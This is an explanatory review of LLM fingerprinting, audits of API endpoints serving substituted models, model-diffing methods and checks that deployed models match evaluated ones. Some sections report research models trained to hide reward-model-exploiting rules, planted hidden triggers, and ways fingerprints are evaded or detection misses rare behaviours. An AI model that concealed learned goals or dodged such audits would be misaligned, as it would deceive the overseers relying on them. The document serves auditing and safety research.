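Selecting the questions improves accuracy when only a few are asked. With two answers to each of ten questions, selected questions gave 81.1% accuracy and random ones 67.5%. Parikh selected questions twice, once on each half of the data, and only four of the ten were the same both times: bird, dessert, landmark and reptile. Many questions carry similar information, so several sets work about equally well.

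The scoring rule makes a larger difference. On the questions that every model had answered eight times, the likelihood score was 92% accurate with forty answers. Counting how many answers matched each model's most common answer was 76% accurate, because it ignores the less common answers that often distinguish models best. Bruckner's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 65% accurate. It compares two distributions by measuring how far each is from their average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one answer per question, the endpoint's estimated distribution puts all its weight on that answer, which poorly estimates how the model usually responds.

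The test answers came from the same collection runs as the fingerprints, which could make the method look better than it is, so Parikh also tested ten models through another provider, DeepInfra, under random code names. The method identified all ten when nearly all 96 questions were asked twice. With only ten trials, though, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 69%.

A hidden system prompt makes identification harder. Parikh asked 14 models 31 of the questions under three conditions: no system prompt, a generic one ("You are a helpful assistant.") and one that named the model Ava. The fingerprints used for comparison came from runs without a system prompt. The generic prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points and the Ava prompt by 9 to 16, depending on the number of questions. Collecting more answers recovered much of the lost accuracy. With all 31 questions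 asked four times, accuracy was 100% without a system prompt, 94% with the generic one and 91% with Ava.

### An audit of 96 endpoints

On October 2, 2026, Parikh used the method to check 96 OpenRouter endpoints listed as serving 13 open models. Each endpoint received all 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20, including several endpoints that Parikh could not score.

Ninety-two endpoints tested as their advertised model. The table lists the other four, and its last column expresses the gap between the two models' scores as average odds per question.

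| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of the claimed model out of 94 | Odds per question against the claimed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 1,100 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | 11 to 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | 2.5 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 1.3 to 1 |

For the 92 that matched, the median odds were about 5 to 1 in favor of the claimed model.

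**Llama 4 Maverick.** The strongest evidence came from the number of input tokens billed, which depends on how the model splits text into tokens. For three short test messages, this endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Gemma 4 endpoints billed the same numbers, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden prompt would not explain these differences of 5, 3 and 3 tokens, because it would add the same number to every message. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Self-identification is weak evidence alone, but here it agrees with the one-word answers and the token counts.

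Parikh reported the finding to the provider and OpenRouter on October 14. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced the counts. By October 20, the endpoint was no longer listed. Ordinary users had probably been reaching it, since Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four came back with this endpoint's token counts.

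This Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning first, unlike other K2.5 endpoints. When Parikh turned reasoning off on those endpoints, the three that gave usable answers were also identified as the older Kimi K2. A difference in settings therefore probably explains the result, though one-word answers can't rule out that the provider was serving K2.

Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 best matched a newer Mistral Small model in two of three runs and an older model, Mixtral 8x22B, in the other. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the old name, or the right model with added text. Added text would explain why the endpoint charged for 12 more tokens than other endpoints did, whatever the message. The token counts can't be used to tell which model was served, because both Mistral Small models split text into tokens the same way.

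The endpoint listed as DeepSeek V4 Flash best matched Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and Grok 4.5 in the next two. It charged for 79 extra tokens, but added text may not explain the mismatch, because two other endpoints charged for the same number and still matched DeepSeek. It also used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions about the date and its instructions, while one of those two used 42 to 485. Parikh thinks the evidence points away from the claimed weights but doesn't identify which model was answering.

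The four mismatches could have come from faulty stored fingerprints, because Parikh had let OpenRouter choose the providers when collecting them. To check this, Parikh rebuilt each claimed model's fingerprint from its other matching endpoints. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that could be rechecked still matched.

### Why the equality test flagged 22 endpoints

Parikh also ran an equality test that compared each endpoint's answers with the pooled answers of other endpoints for the same model. It flagged the four mismatches and 18 endpoints that had passed the identification test. Parikh's correction for multiple tests is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of flagged endpoints on average, so probably only about one of these 22 was flagged by chance.

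The two tests can disagree because an endpoint may differ from other copies of a model and still resemble that model more than any other. In Bruckner's measurements, the median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two providers of the same model, and 0.46 between different models. Given enough answers, an equality test can therefore detect the difference between two typical providers of the same model, even though they are much closer together than two typical different models. However, ten of the 34 pairs of providers were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs.

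Some endpoints were flagged because their settings differed. Of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints, 11 reasoned on nearly every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests. Prompts that providers add can also cause an endpoint to be flagged.

The equality test also depends on its reference answers. Only three endpoints were advertised as serving Llama 4 Maverick, and one of them was serving Gemma 4. The test flagged all three, because half the answers in the pool used to judge each genuine endpoint came from Gemma.

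### What each method counts as a different model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) was an early method for identifying a model from its answers to queries. It uses eight queries and a program trained to recognize 42 model versions, with over 95% accuracy. The program is designed to identify the same model whatever system prompt or temperature an application uses.

That is useful for tracing copies but not for a regulator who has approved one configuration. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each combination of weights, system prompt, temperature and quantization as a separate instance. It reports that LLMmap usually identified an uncensored version of a model as the original.

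FLIPS asks a model for a random sequence of 500 symbols drawn from two options, such as "car" and "sun". Models' sequences aren't truly random, and they deviate from randomness in different ways. For example, the symbol in a truly random sequence changes about half the time from one position to the next, while a model might change it more often. FLIPS computes 57 such statistics and gives them to a trained classifier. Among 237 instances of 25 models, the classifier identified the correct instance 60% of the time from 8 requests and 77% of the time from 32. A version of LLMmap retrained on the same instances reached at most 33%. Most of FLIPS's errors were between instances of the same model with different system prompts or quantization.

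The first version of the FLIPS paper reported 96% accuracy from 8 requests, and later papers, including Parikh's, still cite that figure. The reported accuracy was the result of a data leak. When a statistic was missing, the software filled in that instance's average, calculated from the training and test data together, which revealed which instance the sequence came from. Without the leak, the original method's accuracy was 24.6%. The researchers then redesigned the method to reach the current figures.

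Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, also uses requests for random digits or bits but is meant to ignore changes in settings. They argue that a provider makes no extra money by changing the temperature, so an audit for fraud shouldn't flag it. In one test, IRIS flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time and a different model 78% of the time. From 8 requests for eight random digits each, it identified the correct model among 45 candidates with 85% accuracy, which rose to 90% with 16 requests. It still detects some differences between providers, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model. At temperature zero, repeated requests add almost no information because the model keeps returning the same digits.

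One long answer can replace many short ones. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask a model for 294 numbers between 1 and 355 in a single response. Their classifier identified which of 51 models it was given with 92.7% accuracy from one response and 97.1% from four. Training the classifier took about 3,500 labeled responses, whereas Parikh's method needs only a few answers per question from each new model.

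Knowledge-boundary fingerprints work differently, because they test one claimed model instead of choosing among many. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, look for facts so obscure that a model only just knows them, or gets them wrong in the same way every time. The method has three steps:

1. The tester has the reference model propose obscure numerical facts, and keeps those for which it gives the same answer under different settings. The answer doesn't have to be true.
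2. The tester puts these questions to the reference again, counts how often it departs from its earlier answers, and calculates a 99% upper limit on that rate.
3. The tester puts the same questions to the endpoint and checks whether it departs from the stored answers significantly more often than the limit allows.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the reference was inconsistent with its own answers on 3 of them. This puts the upper limit at about 4.4%, or 10 questions, and an endpoint fails if its answers differ from the reference's on at least 16. One service that resells access to Claude differed on 30 and failed, while another differed on 12 and passed.

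Across 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that might save a provider money or trouble. It raised no false alarms in 44 comparisons of a model with itself (16 at first and 28 later), though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6%, at 95% confidence. The method was also less sensitive to settings than IRIS. When the researchers varied the system prompt, temperature and added documents, it raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while IRIS raised 6.

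In a field test, 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers failed, meaning that their answers didn't match the reference. Some resellers offered the same Claude model at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed at five of seven resellers, compared with one of seven for the more expensive version. A failure doesn't show which model gave the answers.

| Method | Requests or questions | Result | What it is meant to distinguish |
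|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | Over 95% among 42 versions | Model versions, whatever the settings |
| IRIS | 16 | 90% among 45 models | Models, whatever the temperature |
| Forty Questions | 40 | 92.5% among 94 models | Named models at their default settings |
| One Sequence | 1 | 92.7% among 51 models | Named models |
| FLIPS | 32 | 77% among 237 instances | Models and their settings |
| KBF | 105 to 681 | 155 of 155 substitutions detected | One claimed model from any other |

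The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods because each group used different candidates. FLIPS has the lowest score, but it also has the hardest task, since many of its 237 instances are the same model with a slightly different temperature or prompt.

### When the true model is not a candidate

The usual way to handle an open set is to reject every candidate if the best match isn't good enough. AdaptPrint, by Li and colleagues, requires the best candidate to be clearly ahead of the runner-up, while Hu and colleagues trained a separate rejection rule for DistDNA. A stricter rule catches more unknown models but also rejects more known ones.

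*CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, detected 89.9% of samples from unknown models and correctly named 94.7% of those from known ones. The trial included 20 known models and 5 unknown ones, with a target of wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of known samples. Even with these rates, most alarms can be false if unknown models are rare. If only one endpoint in a hundred served an unknown model, about 85% of the "unknown" verdicts would be wrong.

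FLIPS did much worse. About 10% of the samples in its open-set test came from unseen instances. FLIPS detected 41% of these, but only 23% of the samples it labeled unseen were actually unseen. In 1,000 samples, it would make about 39 correct detections and 133 false ones. IRIS also missed most unknown models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of samples from known models, it rejected 26% of unknown ones when the list of candidates had 17 models and only 11% when it had 45. A longer list makes it more likely that an unknown model resembles one of the candidates.

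An unknown model is harder to detect when it is close to a known one. For 91% of FLIPS's unseen samples, the nearest known instance differed in just one respect, such as the system prompt. When every unseen instance differed from every known one in at least two respects, the detector's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

Parikh hasn't tested a rule for rejecting all the candidates when none matches well enough. The DeepSeek endpoint in the audit may show why such a rule is needed. Its best match changed from one lab's model to another's between runs, and the claimed model was never far behind. This could happen if the true model was not among the 94 candidates.

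Testers can't always choose the questions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 15 models was running a simulated cyberattack, using only what the attacking agent sent to decoy services. They were right about 90% of the time.

### What similar answers show about a model's origins

Fingerprints can also suggest that one model was built from another. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. In Parikh's data, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbors. Bruckner found the same pair with different questions. The distance between the two models was 0.141, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers.

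The two closest models in any group are always each other's nearest neighbors, even if all the models were built independently, so being mutual nearest neighbors is not enough to show that two models are related. The Palmyra case is unusual because the distance is small. The two models answer these questions almost identically, and a shared origin is a plausible reason. But the distance doesn't show which model came first, or whether one started from the other's weights, learned from its answers or had similar training data. Hidden text could also affect the result, since OpenRouter recorded 243 input tokens for a one-line question to Palmyra X5.

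The evidence is much less reliable at larger distances. Cogito v2.1, which its developer built from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models in Bruckner's data, at distances of 0.27 to 0.31. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, built from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models, at a similar distance of 0.30, than to any Llama model. Across the collection, a model's nearest neighbor belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

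The lack of a match is weak evidence that a model is original. Ordinary further training can be enough to change a fingerprint, as with Nemotron, whose origins Nvidia had no apparent reason to hide. Someone who has copied a model without permission may also try to weaken the fingerprint on purpose. In their survey of identity methods, Liu and colleagues describe attempts to remove, forge or evade such signals as a standard threat.

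Evidence from inside the models can be stronger. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the patterns of internal activity linked to refusals. On a scale where 1 means the patterns point in the same direction, ordinary derivatives scored above 0.80 against their parent model, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. Derivatives still scored above 0.47 after attempts to break their safety training. The comparison requires access to both models' internals, which the owner of a copied model has little reason to provide.

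## Describing how two models differ

A tester can tell two models apart almost perfectly by a difference that isn't worth acting on. In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ends its answers with a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does not. Hardly any user would notice or care, but anyone who checks the last character can identify the model from one answer, so the total variation distance (TV) is close to 1 on almost any prompt.

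A dangerous difference can be much harder to detect. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On ordinary prompts, its tendency to give harmful advice distinguished it from the original only 3.4% of the time. An observer who saw both models' answers and relied only on that difference would pick the right model 51.7% of the time.

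Accuracy therefore can't show which differences deserve attention, and the worst-case distance helps even less because it is nearly always close to 1. Someone has to describe the differences in words. Researchers call this model diffing, and Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the lines that changed between two versions of a program.

### What makes a description useful

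A useful description predicts answers that nobody has seen yet, says when the difference appears, and concerns something that matters.

Kempf and colleagues measure the first of these with a judge, a language model that reads the description, a new prompt and both models' answers. The judge picks the answer that fits the description better, or says that neither does. It doesn't know which model the description refers to. Two numbers summarize its verdicts:

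frequency = prompts where the judge picks an answer / all prompts

accuracy = picks that match the description / prompts where the judge picks an answer.

An observer who follows the judge's pick when there is one, and guesses otherwise, is right with probability ½ + frequency × (accuracy − ½). The table applies this formula to four of the descriptions. The first three are about the Qwen model, and the fourth is about a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

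| Description | Accuracy | Frequency | Observer's accuracy using only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 51.7% |
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Often makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 58.3% |
| Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 55.3% |

Frequency and accuracy need separate columns because very different descriptions can be equally good for identifying a model. A description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gives the observer 55% accuracy, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The 100% in the first row is based on only 17 verdicts from 500 test prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as 84% at 95% confidence.

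A description of how two models differ can be true under some conditions and false under others. Google DeepMind found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses a request about weapons or severe violence, it often adds a suicide helpline, even if the user hasn't mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro offers a helpline only when the user has mentioned self-harm. "Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions helplines more often" would be a poor summary, because it suggests that the models also differ on prompts where both mention them.

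It is hardest to measure whether a difference matters. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each description was, from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. The plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67. A longer version, with the detail that the advice was often "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution", scored 4.33. The ratings can help sort a long list, but they clearly depend on wording, so a person should decide which differences to follow up.

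### Grouping differences over a shared set of prompts

The simplest way to produce descriptions is to give both models the same prompts and look for patterns. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and adapted an earlier method called VibeCheck. Their version has four steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt with the two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
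2. The software replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, turns each difference into an embedding and groups similar ones. Without the placeholder, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might end up in different groups.
3. A language model summarizes each group in one sentence.
4. The software restores the names and assigns the sentence to the model that the majority of the differences named. It discards the group if that majority is below 65%.

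The judge then checks each sentence, first against the answers that produced it and then against answers to 500 new prompts.

The researchers compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, ideally one per concept. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads both models' answers, and the SAE records which features become active. The method selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and a language model describes them. Kempf and colleagues also gave Llama the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

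Neither method was clearly better. For two fine-tuned models, the descriptions from both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which differed more subtly, the average was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method. The methods differed mainly in their level of detail. The language-model method reported that the preview version "uses tables", while the SAE method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave much shorter answers.

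A tester can easily confirm some descriptions by counting, without asking a language model to judge. For example, the Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the Gemini preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. These counts are better evidence than a language model's verdict, so a tester should count whenever the description allows it.

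The researchers also tried a grey-box method that uses KL divergence to find the tokens where two models' predictions disagree most. It located real disagreements, but most were about formatting, such as whether a formula begins with one dollar sign or two.

### Agents that write their own prompts

To look beyond a fixed set of prompts, Google DeepMind gave the search to an agent, a language model that can take actions and respond to the results. The agent starts with one ordinary request, such as "What is the capital city of Australia?", and has up to ten turns:

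1. **Explore.** The agent writes prompts on varied subjects and requests up to five answers at a time from each model. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** If it notices a pattern, it states what the difference is and when it occurs.
3. **Try to break it.** It writes different prompts, including ones where the hypothesis might fail.
4. **Report.** It describes one difference with the supporting counts, or reports that it found none.

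The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until the evidence is strong, and to be wary of small samples. This warning is needed because chance alone can make identical models look different. Suppose a feature appears in half of each model's answers. In a sample of five answers from each model, the feature will appear in all five from one model and none from the other once in 512 times, on average. An agent that considers 355 independent features of this kind has an even chance of seeing at least one such split between two copies of the same model.

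The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting from a different request each time, and got nearly 50 findings per pair. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the three most interesting. When asked for a fast program to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one standard algorithm and Gemini 3 Pro chose another. In stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the characters' genders and names. Gemini 2.5 Flash also treated a line break in the user's message as a space, so it misread faulty code and declared it correct.

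These findings held up when the team spot-checked them, but claims with words like "always" are based on the few answers an agent can collect in ten turns. Each run also ends with a single finding, so 50 runs can miss some differences. A difference with a 5% chance of being reported in each run has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent runs, while one with a 1% chance per run has a 39% chance.

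The team measured the false-positive rate by running the agent on pairs of identical models, where the only correct report is "no difference". They describe the rate as low and expect it would fall further if a separate agent did the validation.

The team also tested whether the agent could find planted differences, which combined seven triggers with three behaviors: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. A second model checked each prompt for the trigger, and the software added the hidden instruction only if the trigger was present, so the instruction couldn't affect other answers. The triggers ranged from common to rare. All 50 starting requests were in English, four mentioned an animal and none had a spelling mistake. The agent earned half a point for the correct behavior and half a point for the correct trigger, with a quarter point for a version that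 was too narrow.

The agent often solved the puzzle fully or partly, but it was better at finding the changed behavior than what triggered it. The team warns that this may be due to the triggers and behaviors they chose. In one run, one model used British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake. The agent instead reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and it scored zero.

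An agent could look for odd behavior in one model alone, so the team tested whether seeing a second model helps. They used subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or the opposite style of indentation in Python code, and the agent that saw both models almost always did better. Indenting by two spaces instead of four is not strange in itself, so an agent that sees only one model has no reason to mention it. In one such trial, the single-model agent reported that all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby, which may well be true but was not the planted change.

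### The difference both methods missed

Both groups also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. When someone asks it what to wear to a wedding, for example, it suggests women's clothes. Google DeepMind's agent never reported this assumption, but it did find that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with little formatting and was less likely to say it was an AI when a question involved safety. Spot checks suggested these differences were real.

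The team blames the test model, suspecting that fine-tuning a model to show one odd behavior often damages it slightly in other ways, and that this damage can be easier to notice than the intended behavior. If so, the agent worked correctly, and the researchers who built the model changed more than they meant to.

Kempf and colleagues, whose two methods also missed the behavior, offer a different explanation. They confirmed that the model assumed a female user on prompts like the wedding question, but found that only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the original model did so at least as often as the fine-tuned one. The judges were also inconsistent. One judge gave opposite verdicts on two answers that both said to dress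 modestly, "especially for women".

The second explanation fits the grouping methods better. They report many differences at once, so an obvious one doesn't keep them from reporting a subtle one. But even if the fine-tuned model had assumed a female user in 7% of its answers to the 57 prompts, and the original never had, the difference would have appeared in only about 4 of the 1,000 answers, probably too few to form a group.

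Both explanations may be partly right for the agent. It could have asked about wedding clothes, but it stopped at the first difference it could confirm, and the shorter answers appeared almost everywhere. The team could test this by telling the agent which differences it has already found and asking for another, or by starting it with questions about clothes and relationships. If it then found the gender assumption, stopping early would be a better explanation than a flaw in the test model.

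### Reading a fine-tuning goal from logits

Fine-tuning can measurably change a model's logits even when the change rarely shows up in its answers. Suppose that after the words "The weather today is", fine-tuning raises the logit of "chocolate" from 14 below the top token to 12.5 below. The word's probability rises from about 0.8 to 3.7 in a million, so people reading the answers would almost never see the difference. But if most other logits barely move, "chocolate" will be near the top of a list of tokens ranked by how much their logits changed.

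*Diff Mining* (August 2026) uses this to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning. Both models read the same ordinary web text. At each position, the software computes

Δ(v) = logit of token v after fine-tuning − logit of token v before

for every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the K tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token made the list across all positions. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and K = 100. Unlike logit-difference amplification, the method doesn't generate any text, so there is no risk of pushing the model into nonsense.

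The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow 52 odd rules, supposedly because the reward models that score AI answers give higher scores to answers that follow them. One rule was to include chocolate in recipes, even where it makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these rules. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most-raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that another rule concerned, at 14.9%. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be among the 100 at 0.1% of positions. The method produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 rules.

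The researchers got that result by matching the tokens to a list of rules they already had. An auditor without the list would learn that something about the model's handling of Kotlin had changed, but not that the model now avoided one feature of the language. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced color words, which pointed to a rule about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which pointed to a rule about stating probabilities.

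If a model has learned several things, a single list will mix them together. A second version of the method groups tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, it produced one group of cooking words and another of mostly coding words. A third group contained fragments in capital letters, apparently from headings in the training documents.

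Diff Mining requires the logits of both models, and the models must share a tokenizer. It therefore suits developers comparing versions of their own model and anyone who can download both sets of weights, but not most API users.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

With white-box access, a tester can also compare activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads a text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a model and its fine-tuned version read 10,000 random web texts, and software averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The software then translates these averages into related words. Adding the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes makes its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

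The researchers gave these results to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad goal for 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. However, all 33 had narrow training, and when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. General training to make a model a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a typical update. With mixed training data, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio its developers tried.

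Subtracting activations only makes sense if the two models have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and neurons. For other pairs, researchers can use a crosscoder, which learns one list of features that reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. The standard version favors shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve a part of the list for each model's unique features.

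Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen related to the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers turned the feature up, Qwen produced something like propaganda, and when they turned it down, it gave a more truthful answer. Transferring the feature to Llama had almost no effect. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected feature that controls when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses a request on copyright grounds. With this feature turned up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

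Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The Chinese government feature appeared in all five training runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and some narrower ones in only two or three. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some false findings arise when fine-tuning changes how a model represents a concept it already had, because current methods can't distinguish this from a new concept. The review recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

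Crosscoders also tend to miss narrow fine-tuning, because a small change hardly affects how well they reconstruct the activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference between the models. On ten fine-tuned models, this version found features that controlled the trained behavior, and it performed about as well as the simpler activation method.

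Comparing activations and comparing answers work well together. Comparing activations can suggest a subject, such as copyright, that no prompt in a general collection would have raised. But a difference in a feature's activation doesn't show how often users will see a different answer. Measuring that requires prompts on the subject and answers from both models.

### Turning a description back into a measurement

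A tester can check a description by playing the guessing game again, whatever method produced the description. A fresh observer gets the description, a new prompt and one answer, and has to say which model wrote the answer. An accurate description should help the observer guess correctly.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a method around this test. They sort prompts by topic and split each topic in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and describes how the two models differ. A second language model reads that description and single answers from the other part, without being told which model wrote them, and scores each answer from 0 to 100 by which model it fits. They measure success by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. They keep only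 statistically significant descriptions, after a correction meant to limit false ones to 5% of those kept. The process costs about nine cents per description.

They first tested the method on planted differences. They gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, and used prompts about the other 35. The average AUC was 0.94 on the topic that produced the description and 0.88 on other topics. An AUC of A implies an average TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), so an AUC of 0.94 implies an average TV of at least 0.65, apart from sampling error.

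In every run, at least one description named the planted persona, but on average only 65% of topics produced such a description. The descriptions that did not name it still had an average AUC of 0.90, because they described related traits. A description can therefore predict answers very well without identifying what changed.

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real changes. The largest was training a Llama model on another model's reasoning, where 108 of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. The second was an edit to ten facts in a different Llama model, where 41 of 135 passed. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union when asked about something else, and one of the edits was about Albania's capital. A standard yes-or-no test of personality had shown almost no change.

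The third was a model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts, which is evidence that the method doesn't produce false differences. On prompts that asked for continuations of short texts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed. Their average AUC was 0.59, which is probably a little high because the same answers were used to select and score the descriptions. On other topics the average was 0.55.

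A description can pass the test even if part of it is false. Suppose someone describes the fine-tuned Qwen model as giving "short and harmful advice". Its answers are about a seventh as long as the original's, so an observer could identify it from length alone, and the description would pass even if the claim about harm were false. The tester should test "short" and "harmful" separately, using answers of similar length to test "harmful".

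New prompts, written from the description, make the test stricter and reduce the number of answers it needs. On ordinary prompts, an observer who uses the difference in harmful advice to tell the models apart is right 51.7% of the time, and a tester would need about 9,400 pairs of answers to distinguish that from guessing with 95% power. On prompts that invite such advice, a much smaller test may be enough. With 200 single answers, for instance, an observer has to get at least 113 right to beat guessing at the 5% level, and an observer whose true accuracy is 60% has an 86% chance of reaching that number.

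The tester should also write prompts just outside the stated conditions. In one of Google DeepMind's trials, the hidden rule was to answer in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model used French for prompts under about 175 characters, and got full marks because the two conditions usually predict the same language. They predict different languages for a prompt of 25 long words or 35 very short ones. A few answers to each of these prompts would show that the language depends on the number of words.

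## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated

A safety evaluation applies to particular weights running with a particular system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings. People who rely on the results need to know that the public service still uses that setup, or at least behaves the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, can expose problems in a deployed model but can't verify that it is the right model.

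### From the safety report to the service

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders can connect a published evaluation to the model a company serves. They covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions about each company, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When no company seemed to have a feature, they searched again for one that did. In the table, a "snapshot" is one fixed version of a model.

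| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that an API answer came from the evaluated system | 0 of 9 |

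The model behind a general name can change many times. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. It is even harder to tell which snapshot a chatbot uses, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses this.

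Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as only a partial success. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that the evaluations used the released snapshot. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those figures are useful as a cautious estimate, but they don't describe the released model.

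The study measures what companies disclose, so a company with complete internal records can still score zero on the last row. Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if any part of them changes. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

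### Why a stable name matters

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare this situation with ordinary software, where a report of a security flaw lists the affected versions and anyone can check whether they have one. The paper calls a safety claim "bound" if its identifier leads to the same configuration wherever and whenever people use the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one they are using. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o too agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier didn't know whether their findings still held.

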